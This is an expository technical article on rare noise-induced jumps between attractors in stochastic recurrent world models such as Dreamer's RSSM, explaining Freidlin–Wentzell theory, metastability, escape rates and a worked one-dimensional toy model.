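# Noise-induced transitions between attractors in stochastic recurrent world models

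## Recurrent world models and where their randomness enters

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions. A robot's controller, for example, can use it as a simulator to test actions before the robot moves. A recurrent world model predicts one step at a time and feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next. It also draws random numbers at every step, because the same situation can have more than one outcome.

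Suppose an engineer uses a model of a two-legged walking robot to predict the next few seconds from an ordinary upright stance, and repeats this thousands of times with the same stance and the same controller choosing the actions. In nearly every prediction, the robot walks. Very occasionally, it stumbles, falls and stays on the ground. The runs differ only in their random numbers, so the question is how often the model switches from walking to falling by chance.

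Counting falls works badly when they are rare, because an event that happens once in ten million runs takes far more than ten million runs to measure. Physicists and chemists met the same difficulty long ago. *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* (Yan, 2026) traces their answer to Hendrik Kramers, whose 1940 work gave the rate at which noise carries a system over an energy barrier. From the late 1960s, the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell extended such results to systems that have no energy function, as is usual for neural networks. Their theory provides a way to estimate, from a system's equations, how rare a noise-induced transition (a jump, for short) will be and which route it will take.

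### One step of the model

The recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, comes from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, who wanted an agent to plan from camera images. The model keeps a compressed description of the situation, called the latent state, in two parts. In the notation that later papers settled on, one step is

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t).$$

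Here $a$ is the action. The deterministic part $h$ serves as memory, and a recurrent neural network $f$ updates it. The random part $z$ is sampled at each step from a distribution that a small network computes from $h$. In the 2019 model, $h$ has 200 numbers and $z$ has 30, each drawn from its own Gaussian. Other networks predict the image and reward from $(h, z)$. These outputs don't feed back into the latent state, so they don't affect its predicted trajectory.

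While the robot is running and a camera image $x_t$ is available, the model instead draws $z_t$ from the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, which depends on the image. The distribution without the image is the prior. Training penalises the gap between the two, so the prior comes to approximate the posterior without using the image.

Hafner and colleagues trained a version of their model with no random part, which is one possible way to prevent unwanted jumps, but the agent failed to learn. They suggest that the tasks look random to an agent that cannot see the full starting state, and that noise may also give plans a margin of safety. They removed the noise during training, so their experiment does not show how replacing each random draw with its mean would affect a finished model.

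### Predictions without a camera

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of running a trained RSSM. In a prior rollout, the model draws every $z$ from the prior and receives no images after the start. In a posterior-informed rollout, it predicts only one step at a time, each time from a latent state corrected using the newest image.

Jumps are a problem for prior rollouts. Suppose an unlucky draw leads the model to predict that the robot is starting to fall, while the real robot keeps walking. In a posterior-informed rollout, that draw doesn't affect later predictions, because the next step starts again from the posterior. In a prior rollout, the draw enters $h$ at the next step and affects every later prediction.

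Agents rely heavily on prior rollouts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which trains its controller on imagined trajectories about 16 steps long. The same paper shows an RSSM predicting 45 frames of a four-legged robot's motion from five starting images and a list of actions. For each decision, the planner in the 2019 paper tries 1,000 action sequences in each of ten rounds and samples one 12-step predicted path per sequence, for a total of 120,000 random steps. A jump with a one in 100,000 chance per step would therefore occur about once per decision.

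However, any single path will nearly always miss it. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) similarly criticizes Dreamer for learning a whole distribution over latent states but rolling out only one sample from it, which narrows the range of futures the agent trains on.

Some uses of an RSSM avoid the problem. In *DWMP*, Jin, Ma and Gao (2026) use one to help a Unitree G1 humanoid robot through fields of obstacles. The walking controller reads features that the model computes from live depth images, so it acts on the posterior rather than on imagined prior rollouts and the jumps in them.

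### A map driven by random numbers

A prior rollout still needs actions. If a fixed policy $\pi$, one that has stopped learning, chooses each action from the current latent state, so that $a_t = \pi(h_t, z_t)$, then the distribution of the next latent state depends only on the current one, and in the same way at every step. The latent states then form a time-homogeneous Markov chain, which most of the theory of rare transitions assumes. This assumption fails when a planner supplies a predetermined sequence of actions or when the policy is still learning, because the transition rule then changes over time.

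A stochastic policy keeps the chain homogeneous but adds a second source of noise. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a generic procedure that samples both an action and a latent state at every imagined step. DreamerV3 does the same, and its training includes a bonus for keeping actions varied. Berger and colleagues instead used a greedy policy when comparing predicted and real motion, which left only the latent noise. A jump rate estimated with sampled actions may not hold for greedy ones, or the reverse.

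With Gaussian latents there is a convenient way to separate the randomness from everything else:

$$z_t = \mu(h_t) + \sigma(h_t)\,\xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The networks supply the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviations $\sigma$, and $\xi_t$ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers that have nothing to do with the state. Training code already uses this form, because it lets gradients pass through the sampling step. Substituting it into the update for $h$, with the fixed policy in place, gives

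$$h_{t+1} = f\big(h_t,\, z_t,\, \pi(h_t, z_t)\big) = F(h_t, \xi_t).$$

So $h$ forms a Markov chain by itself, and the whole prior rollout is a deterministic map $F$ that takes in 30 new random numbers at each step. (DreamerV3 draws $z$ from categorical distributions, for which this rewriting does not work as it stands.)

Freidlin–Wentzell theory also needs a noise scale $\varepsilon$ that multiplies the variance, as in $z_t = \mu(h_t) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma(h_t)\,\xi_t$. The theorems describe the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. A trained RSSM runs at $\varepsilon = 1$, so whether its noise is weak depends on the learned $\sigma$.

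### Attractors, basins and saddles

Replacing every random draw with its mean gives the noise-free dynamics, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, 0)$. This differs from averaging many rollouts. Because $f$ is nonlinear, the average result of a noisy step is generally not the result of a step with average noise.

A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the noise-free dynamics leaves unchanged, so $F(h^*, 0) = h^*$. Researchers look for fixed points in trained recurrent networks by minimising $\tfrac12\lVert F(h,0) - h\rVert^2$, a method that *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces to Sussillo and Barak. If all eigenvalues of the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at the fixed point are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the point is stable and nearby states move back towards it.

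An attractor is a set of states that the noise-free dynamics never leaves and that draws in all nearby states. The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point, but an attractor can also be a cycle. In the robot example, lying still on the ground would be a fixed point and a steady gait would be a cycle. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that the noise-free dynamics carries to it, and a basin boundary separates one basin from the next. The boundary often contains a saddle, a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. A robot balanced exactly between recovering and toppling would be close to a saddle.

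Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *V-MORALS*, computed basins of this kind for a simulated humanoid with a controller for getting up. They learned latent dynamics from sequences of images, divided the latent space into cells, and pushed the corners of each cell forward through the learned dynamics to see which other cells it could reach. The attractors are groups of cells that a trajectory can circle in forever but cannot leave. For the humanoid, one basin led to success and another to failure. The latent dynamics has no noise, so the starting cell determines the outcome. The latent space also has few dimensions, because the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension, which makes a grid infeasible for an $h$ of 200 numbers.

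Knowing the basins and eigenvalues exactly is not enough to determine how often jumps occur. Yan illustrates this with a simulated ecosystem that has two stable states, A and B. Over a long noisy run, the system spent more than 64% of its time near A, even though it recovers from small disturbances almost twice as fast at B (a rate of 0.093 against 0.047). Eigenvalues describe the response to a small disturbance, but a jump results from a large one or from many small ones that happen to push in the same direction.

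### A toy model with two attractors

One dimension is enough for all of these parts, and it allows calculation by hand. The toy model is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,(x_t - x_t^3) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon\eta}\;\xi_t, \qquad \eta = 0.1,$$

with $\xi_t$ a standard Gaussian number. It is a worked illustration, and nobody trained it on data. Let $x$ near 1 stand for walking and $x$ near −1 for lying on the ground.

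Without noise the state stays put where $x - x^3 = 0$, at −1, 0 and 1. Close to either 1 or −1, each step shrinks the remaining distance by a factor of 0.8, so both are attractors. Close to 0, each step multiplies the distance by 1.1. In one dimension that repelling point plays the part of the saddle. Positive starting values end at 1 and negative ones at −1, so the basin boundary is 0. (Beyond about 3.3 in either direction a step overshoots to the other side, but at small $\varepsilon$ the noise almost never takes the state that far.)

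With noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each step adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the state fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Moving from 1 to the boundary in one step would take a draw more than seven standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of less than one in a trillion. But between 0 and 1 the pull back towards 1 never exceeds 0.04 per step, well below the typical size of the noise, so a run of moderately negative draws can carry the state to the boundary. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise in one step has a standard deviation of 0.45, nearly half the distance from 1 to the boundary, and the two states can no longer meaningfully be called long-lived.

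The formula uses time step $\eta$ to discretize the continuous equation $dX = (X - X^3)\,dt + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,dW$, where $W$ is Brownian motion. Yan writes the noise term as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma\,dW$, so $\sigma = \sqrt2$ for the toy model.

### RSSMs in 2026, and what anyone has tested

The RSSM is seven years old, and researchers still build on it. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) call Dreamer a prominent baseline and compare it with two relatives. TWISTER replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, and R2I replaces it with a structured state-space layer, which is designed for long sequences. In the smallest of their two-dimensional mazes, the RSSM scored 121 and the transformer 85. In the largest, where memory matters most, the RSSM scored 46, the transformer 72 and R2I 172. Both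 relatives draw a random $z$ at each step, so the question about jumps applies to them too, although a transformer's Markov state would have to include the past steps it attends to.

Other recent world models differ in whether they use recurrent states. The three Dreamer variants compared in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) all keep the recurrent latent dynamics. A position paper, *World Models Are the Right Foundation for Simulating Mars Terraforming* (2026), recommends an RSSM where data are scarce, arguing that a large transformer would overfit. It lists DreamerV4 among the transformer models. According to *Frozen in a Frame* (2026), designers of the newer JEPA models, which predict learned features instead of pixels, gave up recurrent states to make training stable and parallel.

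The theory of rare jumps has been proved rigorously. Yan presents it informally, cites the proofs, and notes that it also covers discrete-time processes, which include RSSMs. The theorems hold in the limit of vanishing noise, and they give the exponent of an escape time but not the factor in front of it.

There are fewer measurements on trained networks. Berger and colleagues found that prior rollouts of RSSMs drift towards familiar regions of latent space, but left a formal account of these attractors to future work. Two studies of plain recurrent networks had different results. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks of 128 neurons learned random processes with three, four and five wells, and their activity jumped between the wells. The networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) also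 switched between distinct modes of output, but they had a single fixed point, and noise kept them circling through slow regions around it. A model that alternates between walking and falling therefore does not necessarily have an attractor for each.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a Freidlin–Wentzell calculation, or any escape rate, for a trained RSSM. The closest related work, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), applies Kramers' escape problem to loops in which a language model keeps repeating the same text. In that setting, escape is the desired outcome.

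## What counts as an attractor and a jump when noise never stops

Attractors and basins belong to the noise-free dynamics. With a fresh Gaussian draw at every step, a basin no longer holds a trajectory for ever. A Gaussian number can be arbitrarily large, so there is always some chance, however tiny, that the next few draws push the state over the boundary. In an endless rollout of the toy model, this is certain to happen sooner or later. (An RSSM's recurrent network squashes very large inputs, so for a trained model this is a reasonable expectation and not a theorem.)

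### Fast settling and slow exit

When noise never stops, an attractor can still be treated as a metastable region, a part of the state space where trajectories settle much faster than they leave. Trajectories have settled when the distribution of states among those still inside no longer depends on where each one began.

Once a trajectory has settled, its chance of leaving at the next step stays nearly the same however long it has already stayed. If that chance is $p$, the fraction of trajectories still inside after $n$ more steps is

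$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

and the mean wait is $1/p$ steps. This $p$ is the escape rate. With $p = 0.002$, the mean wait is 500 steps, but half of the trajectories leave within 347 steps and about 14% stay for more than 1,000. A trajectory that has lasted 1,000 steps is no closer to leaving than one that has just settled.

In the toy model, a small deviation from $x = 1$ shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 21 steps. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the state takes several hundred steps on average to cross to the other attractor, much longer than it takes to settle. At $\varepsilon = 1$, crossing takes only a few dozen steps, which is hardly longer than settling, so a constant escape rate would describe the crossings poorly.

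The definition also limits where an escape rate applies. For example, a short imagined trajectory in DreamerV3 that starts from an unusual state may end before it has settled.

Neuroscientists use a similar definition. In *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks*, Brinkman, Yan and colleagues (2022) review how brain activity stays in one pattern, typically for 0.3 to 3 seconds, and then switches to another. They explain these switches as large fluctuations pushing the system out of stable fixed points of the deterministic dynamics. They note that physicists often use "metastable" for a state on its way to a final one with lower energy, whereas the review covers repeated switching. Both kinds of transition can occur in a world model. A predicted robot's fall is a one-way jump unless its controller can make it stand up again, in which case jumps can go in both directions.

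The same review describes deterministic systems that linger and switch without noise, because their trajectories pass close to one saddle after another. So a long stay followed by a sudden change is not enough to identify a jump.

### Five things that look like jumps

Suppose a rollout starts from a latent state that decodes to a robot in mid-stumble, and ten steps later the predicted robot is walking steadily. The state may have started in the walking basin, in which case the noise-free dynamics carried it to the attractor. Rerunning the rollout from the same start with every random draw replaced by its mean tests for this kind of relaxation. If the state still ends up in the walking region, noise was not needed. When the start is very close to a basin boundary, noise can determine which way the state goes before it has settled anywhere. Counting jumps only after the settling time excludes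 these cases.

A jump is an event within the model, whereas compounding prediction error is a disagreement between the model and the real environment. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this error in TD-MPC2, a world model they trained on a swinging pendulum. They scored its predictions against the simulator, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction that the pendulum doesn't move. The standard configuration scored 0.58 over 10 steps and −0.01 over 25. Noise-induced jumps can't explain that decline, because TD-MPC2's latent transitions involve no random draws.

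If the system is chaotic, even a perfect model drifts away from a reference trajectory after a small disturbance, as *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) notes, so a large error is weak evidence of a jump. A model can also track a trajectory well for a while and still have an attractor of a completely different shape, so a small error is weak evidence that the model has the right basins. A better test is to run the model many times from the same start and compare the rollouts. Compounding error normally shows up in most of them and persists with the noise off, while a rare jump separates a few rollouts from the rest.

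A changed action can also move the state. If a planner commands the robot to lie down, the predicted robot will end up on the ground without any unlucky draw. This can be tested by running the old and new action sequences with the noise off. If only the new one leads to the ground, the action caused the switch. Under a fixed greedy policy, however, actions depend on the latent state, so an unlucky draw may lead the policy to choose a bad action that completes the fall. That still counts as a jump, since the policy is part of the map $F$.

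Sometimes there is no barrier to cross at all. Trained recurrent networks can have a line of states that are almost fixed points, with a strong pull towards the line but hardly any pull along it. Noise then moves the state along the line in a random walk, and after a long time it may reach a region that decodes to something quite different. Two measurements distinguish this from a jump:

- In a random walk, the mean squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps. Before a jump, it levels off, because the attractor keeps pulling the state back.
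- Halving the noise variance doubles the time a random walk needs to cover a given distance. The waiting time for a jump grows exponentially as noise weakens. In the toy model, going from $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to $0.05$ makes it about ten times longer.

The last look-alike is a change in the attractors themselves. *One-shot prediction of noise-induced bifurcations with reservoir computing* (Akashi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a noise-induced transition, which crosses a boundary between attractors that already exist without noise, from a noise-induced bifurcation, in which noise creates an attractor that doesn't exist without it. The paper's test uses the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average exponential rate at which two copies of the system separate when they start from almost the same state and receive identical random draws. A positive exponent indicates chaos, and the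 copies merge if it is negative. If the exponent changes sign as the noise gets stronger, this indicates a bifurcation.

They demonstrate this on three standard systems. The logistic map $y \to 3.54\,y(1-y)$ cycles through four values without noise, but random disturbances of up to about 0.016 per step make it chaotic. A map modelling the Belousov–Zhabotinsky chemical reaction does the reverse: it is chaotic without noise and becomes orderly with it. The Lorenz system, at a setting with two stable fixed points, becomes chaotic as noise increases and then orderly again. (In the Lorenz runs, the noise was about as large as the attractor, and the researchers caution that the usual conditions for a Lyapunov exponent to exist may not hold there.)

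Akashi and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on noisy data and then ran them with the noise off. For a simulated magnetic oscillator, the network settled into a regular cycle that was absent from its training data. An RSSM could behave similarly, so an attractor found by switching off its noise might have no counterpart in its ordinary rollouts. Some metastable regions at $\varepsilon = 1$ might also not correspond to any attractor of the noise-free model.

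One can check this by raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 in small steps and tracking the exponent and the distribution of visited states. The distribution matters because noise can add a peak to it without changing the sign of the exponent. If a region exists at weak noise and trajectories merely leave it more often as $\varepsilon$ rises, its exits are jumps. If the region first appears at, for example, $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it has no noise-free basin for which to calculate an escape barrier.

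### How trained RSSMs return to familiar states

The most direct evidence about attractors in trained RSSMs comes from Berger and colleagues. They studied whether a common warning signal works in these models. The signal is the disagreement among several networks trained to predict the next latent state, which should be high where the model has seen little data.

They used four simulated control tasks, which were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah run, a one-legged robot hop and a two-legged walker run. For each task, they trained five runs with different random seeds, each for a million environment steps. They did this for an RSSM with Gaussian latents and for one with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. They measured disagreement across an ensemble of five networks. For each trained run, they generated 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starts, then picked the ten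 states with the least disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the most as unfamiliar ones.

They projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew arrows showing the average one-step movement in each part of the plane, to see where the rollouts went. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts moved towards the main streams of arrows, where training data was plentiful. This attraction appeared in all four tasks and with both kinds of latents. A model that predicts joint positions and velocities directly instead became unstable from unfamiliar starts.

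The researchers then checked the rollouts' accuracy. They trained an extra decoder to read body positions from the latent state, and compared these with the positions reached when the simulator executed the same actions. In prior rollouts, the error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement, however, stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar ones it began high but soon fell to the same level, even as the predictions got worse.

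Prior rollouts also consistently overestimated rewards, whereas one-step predictions from image-corrected states were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions are mostly those with good performance, since a trained policy performs well most of the time. In the walking example, the model's rollouts would tend to return to walking even when the real robot is about to fall.

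The errors in position and reward are averages over hundreds or thousands of rollouts, but the evidence for attraction is weaker. It comes from two-dimensional projections of the best-performing run of each task, and the researchers call it qualitative and ask readers to treat it as an observation. It also does not show jumps between separate basins. The rollouts began outside the familiar regions and moved in, which is consistent with relaxation from an unusual start. The researchers did not run the models with the noise off or count how often a settled rollout left one region for another.

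Ensemble disagreement would probably not reveal a jump that ends in a familiar region, because the networks make similar predictions there. Disagreement might rise briefly while the state crosses the less familiar ground between two regions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Shrinking motion and local contraction

Several other studies from 2026 measured how latent dynamics pull states together or push them apart. The strength of the pull determines the settling time, and if the dynamics pulled states together everywhere, there could be no second attractor.

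*Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) studies a DreamerV3 model of a walking robot. It reports that the predicted movement per step shrinks over a rollout, but gives no separate figure for this. Its main measurement compares the height and vertical speed of the robot's body at each step with what constant velocity would give. In the model's rollouts, the mean squared difference was 0.0077 over 16 steps and 0.0026 over 64. In real physics, it was far smaller, at 0.000042 and 0.000086, but it spiked when a foot touched the ground. The model's rollouts had a short initial disturbance and then stayed smooth, with no such spikes.

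A steady gait is a cycle, so its movement should not die away. A rollout that keeps slowing down may be heading for a fixed point or stuck in a slow region, even if its decoded images still resemble walking. The model's statistic also stayed flat as the ground became more slippery, while the real controller's reward dropped from about 650 to 200. The rollouts were based on only five observed steps, which gave little evidence of the change, but noise cannot produce a realistic slip if the model does not represent slipping.

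In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) measured contraction directly in deterministic models that predict learned features. They started rollouts from different frames and divided the distance between the predictions by the distance between the true states. A ratio below 1 means the model is merging situations that should remain distinct. With a transformer as the predictor, the ratio after 30 to 70 steps ranged from 0.63 for a pole on a cart to 0.92 for a motor-driven pendulum.

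Short training sequences make this hard to notice. If each step multiplies distances by 0.99, they shrink to 92% over the eight steps used in training, but to about 60% over 50 steps. The researchers' own model avoids the problem with a step that preserves volume in latent space exactly. Such a map cannot have a stable fixed point, because a stable fixed point shrinks the volume of the neighbourhood around it, so the model has no basins of the kind that escape theory assumes. It also can't represent strong friction, which brings a fallen robot to rest in the real world.

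Other models stretch the distances between latent states. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, predicted 20 steps ahead from pairs of latent states, measured the factor by which the distance between each pair grew, and reported the 95th percentile over all pairs. They varied a training term that penalizes inconsistent predictions over many steps. A stronger penalty cut the growth factor from 4.96 to 1.01 for videos of drifting digits, but only from 2.51 to 1.74 for a pendulum, and the factor stayed near 3 for a pole on a cart. When they added noise of relative strength $\eta$ to the digit model during training, the factor rose almost linearly, as $1.23 + 1.82\eta$. They used recurrent networks without an RSSM's random latents, and they list RSSMs as still to be tested.

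A system with attractors can still have a growth factor above 1. In the toy model without noise, the states 0.1 and −0.1 start 0.2 apart and end 2 apart because each goes to a different attractor, while 0.8 and 1.2 converge. A percentile over random pairs mixes pairs that separate with pairs that converge. Estimating a settling time therefore requires measuring contraction separately within each region.

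More contraction does not always improve prediction. In *Koopman Dreamer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the deterministic update of a Dreamer model with one whose linear part has an adjustable spectral radius, the largest factor by which it multiplies any component per step. They trained six versions on simulated drone navigation and compared predictions 64 steps ahead. The version with a radius of 0.849 had the lowest latent error, 0.014, but the version with a radius of 0.881 best predicted the drone's laser range readings and velocity. Latent error rose from 0.052 at a radius of 0.943 to 2.27 at 1.026. Each version learns its own latent coordinates, so comparing errors in observable quantities is fairer.

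They also derive a bound that explains the pattern. Suppose each step multiplies an existing error by at most $\kappa$ and adds at most $\delta$. Starting from no error, the total after $H$ steps is at most

$$\delta\,\frac{1-\kappa^H}{1-\kappa} \qquad (\kappa \neq 1),$$

which levels off when $\kappa$ is below 1 and can grow geometrically when it is above 1. In their model, $\kappa$ is the spectral radius plus a term for how the effect of an action depends on the state, so a radius below 1 does not guarantee contraction.

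If $\kappa$ is below 1 everywhere, any two trajectories with the same actions and the same random draws merge. Under a constant action there can then be only one attractor, so jumps between basins are impossible. This argument fails when a policy chooses the actions, because the policy may respond to two different states in ways that keep them apart.

### Finding metastable regions in a trained model

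The following procedure combines standard steps, but nobody appears to have published all of it for a trained RSSM.

1. Fix the policy, including whether it samples its actions. Then collect several thousand starting states. Most can be posterior states from recorded episodes, and some should come from late in noisy prior rollouts. Include recorded falls and other failures, because otherwise the search may never reach the unsafe basin.

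2. Roll each state forward with the noise off until it stops changing or starts to repeat. Fifty steps may be far too few. With a contraction of 0.99 per step, a deviation needs about 460 steps to shrink to 1%. Categorical latents need a substitute for the mean, since the average of several classes is not itself a class. Taking the most probable class works, but it defines a different noise-free map, so the attractors may differ too.

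3. Cluster the endpoints using the full latent state, as a two-dimensional projection can make separate attractors overlap. For a gait, compare the last few cycles of each trajectory instead of its final state. Otherwise, different phases of the same walk look like different attractors. Then disturb each candidate slightly and check that it returns.

4. Switch the noise back on and run long rollouts at $\varepsilon = 1$. Draw a small core around each attractor, and record a jump only when the trajectory enters the core of another one. If every crossing of the basin boundary counted, a state that hovers near it would produce dozens of false jumps. Brinkman and colleagues show a similar safeguard in recordings from rats, where a moment counts as belonging to a pattern only if its probability exceeds 0.8.

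5. Make a histogram of the dwell times in each region, and plot the logarithm of the fraction of trajectories still inside against the number of steps. After the settling time, a metastable region gives a nearly straight line with slope $-p$. Rollouts from different starts should give the same slope. If the line keeps bending, the region may contain several smaller ones, or the state may be diffusing slowly. If noise carries the state between two clusters about as fast as it settles within them, treat them as one region.

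6. Repeat the noisy rollouts at several smaller values of $\varepsilon$ to check for slow diffusion and noise-induced bifurcation.

Dropping rollouts that end before the trajectory leaves the region would remove the longest stays and make jumps look too frequent. If dwell times are exponential, dividing the number of exits by the total number of steps spent in the region after settling, including steps from these rollouts, estimates the jump rate without this bias. With 100 exits, the statistical error is about 10%.

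Even if no exits are observed, the data set an upper limit on the escape rate. Ten million settled steps without an exit imply, at 95% confidence, a rate below about three in ten million per step.

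## The cost of a path against the dynamics

When jumps are too rare to count, Freidlin–Wentzell theory uses the lowest-cost path from one metastable region to another to estimate how rare they are. A path's cost depends on how far the random draws must stray from their means to produce it.

### From unlikely draws to the action

Write $F(x) = x + \eta(x - x^3)$ for the noise-free map of the toy model. If the state moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$, the draw at that step must have been

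$$\xi_t = \frac{x_{t+1} - F(x_t)}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon\eta}}.$$

A standard Gaussian draw has a probability density proportional to $e^{-\xi^2/2}$. Draws at different steps are independent, so their densities multiply and the exponents add. The density of a whole path is therefore proportional to

$$e^{-S/\varepsilon}, \qquad S = \sum_t \frac{\big(x_{t+1} - F(x_t)\big)^2}{4\eta}.$$

The sum $S$ is the action. It is zero only if the path follows the noise-free map at every step. $S$ does not depend on the noise scale $\varepsilon$, so changing $\varepsilon$ doesn't change which path has the smallest action.

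Going from the attractor at 1 to the basin boundary at 0 in a single step costs 2.5. With two steps, the best path stops at about 0.47 on the way and costs 1.34. With 16 steps the cost is about 0.31, and with unlimited time it falls to almost exactly 0.25. Splitting the move lowers the cost because the cost is quadratic in the size of each push, so two pushes of half the size together cost half as much as one full push. But the dynamics pull the state back towards 1 at every step, and the noise has to counteract that pull, so the cost never falls to zero.

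As the time step shrinks, the sum becomes an integral. For the equation $dX = b(X)\,dt + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma\,dW$, Yan derives

$$S = \frac12 \int_0^T \big|\sigma^{-1}\big(\dot x - b(x)\big)\big|^2\,dt,$$

where $\dot x$ is the velocity along the path and $b$, the drift, is the velocity without noise.

### The large deviation principle

A jump can follow infinitely many paths, and its probability combines all of them. When noise is weak, the path with the lowest cost dominates. If one path has a cost of 0.25 and another 0.30, the first is only 1.6 times as likely at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but about 150 times as likely at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The ratio grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$.

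The large deviation principle turns this into a precise statement. In words, the probability of a set of paths shrinks exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, at a rate equal to the lowest action in the set. In symbols, for every closed set of paths $C$ and every open set $G$,

$$\limsup_{\varepsilon\to 0}\, \varepsilon \log P_\varepsilon(C) \le -\inf_{C} S, \qquad \liminf_{\varepsilon\to 0}\, \varepsilon \log P_\varepsilon(G) \ge -\inf_{G} S.$$

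There are separate bounds for closed sets, which include their boundary, and open sets, which don't, because the boundary of some sets contains a path with lower action than any path in the interior. For ordinary sets, such as all paths that start at 1 and pass below 0 within 16 steps, the two bounds agree, and $\varepsilon \log P_\varepsilon$ tends to minus the lowest action in the set.

The principle discards every factor that grows or shrinks more slowly than an exponential. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (Touchette, 2009) shows this with the average of $n$ Gaussian numbers. The exact density of this average is a constant times $\sqrt n$ times an exponential in $n$, and the approximation keeps only the exponential.

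The action alone is not enough to calculate the probability of a jump. In the toy model at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, crossing in one step has an action of 2.5, which gives an estimate of $e^{-25}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$. The exact probability is $7.7 \times 10^{-13}$, about 18 times smaller. This ratio grows as the noise weakens, but much more slowly than the exponential shrinks.

### The cheapest way out of a basin

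The quasi-potential $V(x)$ is the least action needed to reach $x$ from the attractor, however many steps it takes. The path that achieves or approaches this minimum is the minimum action path. The lowest value of $V$ on the basin boundary is the escape cost, which sets the exponent of the average escape time.

For the toy model, a little algebra gives all three. Let $U(x) = x^4/4 - x^2/2$, so that $F(x) = x - \eta U'(x)$. One can picture $U$ as the height of a landscape on which the noise-free dynamics slides downhill. Write $\Delta$ for the step $x_{t+1} - x_t$. The cost of that step is then

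$$\frac{(\Delta + \eta U')^2}{4\eta} = \frac{(\Delta - \eta U')^2}{4\eta} + U'(x_t)\,\Delta.$$

The last term sums to roughly $U(x) - U(1)$ over any path from 1 to $x$. The squared term on the right is zero if every step satisfies $\Delta = \eta U'$, meaning that the path climbs $U$ as fast as the noise-free dynamics would descend it. The minimum cost is therefore roughly the increase in $U$. Since $U$ is 1/4 higher at the saddle than at the attractor, the escape cost is about 1/4.

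A small correction arises because $U'(x_t)\,\Delta$ uses the slope at the start of each step. To second order in $\Delta$,

$$U'(x_t)\,\Delta \approx U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t) - \tfrac12 U''(x_t)\,\Delta^2.$$

Along the cheapest path $\Delta \approx \eta U'$, so the corrections add up to $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\int U''U'\,dx = -\tfrac{\eta}{4}U'(x)^2$. Adjusting the path to exploit them would change the cost only at order $\eta^2$. The result is

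$$V(x) = U(x) - U(1) - \frac{\eta}{4}\,U'(x)^2 + O(\eta^2).$$

Discrete steps lower the cost of reaching points on the slope. At $x = 0.5$, the cost is 0.137, compared with 0.141 in continuous time. The first-order correction vanishes at the saddle because the slope is zero there. The second-order term reduces the cost at the saddle to $1/4 - \eta^2/48$, or 0.2498 for $\eta = 0.1$.

A linear map provides a check on the formula for $V$. Klebaner and Liptser (1996), in *Large Deviations for Past-Dependent Recursions*, studied $x \to ax$ with Gaussian noise added at each step. For $|a| < 1$, their formula for the cost of reaching 1 from 0 approaches $\tfrac12(1-a^2)$ as the number of steps grows. With $a = 1 - \eta k$ and the toy model's noise, this limit becomes $k/2 - \eta k^2/4$, which matches the formula for $V$ when $U = kx^2/2$.

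### What the cheapest path looks like

Högnäs and Jung (2019), in *Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes*, minimised the same kind of sum for several nonlinear maps. Setting its derivative to zero gives a simple rule for the pushes $s_t = x_t - F(x_{t-1})$ that the noise must supply:

$$s_t = F'(x_t)\,s_{t+1}.$$

In the toy model, the slope $F'$ is 0.8 at the attractor and 1.1 at the saddle. The pushes therefore grow by about a quarter per step at first and shrink by about 9% per step near the end. The largest push, about 0.077, comes near $x = 0.58$, where the pull towards 1 is strongest. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is roughly half a standard deviation. No single draw on the lowest-cost path is unusual, so a monitor that looked for extreme latent draws would miss this jump.

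The path is also slow, taking about 41 steps to get from 0.95 to 0.05 and even longer at the ends, because motion becomes very slow near the attractor and the saddle. As Yan notes, a path that starts exactly at a stable fixed point reaches its lowest cost only in the limit of infinite time.

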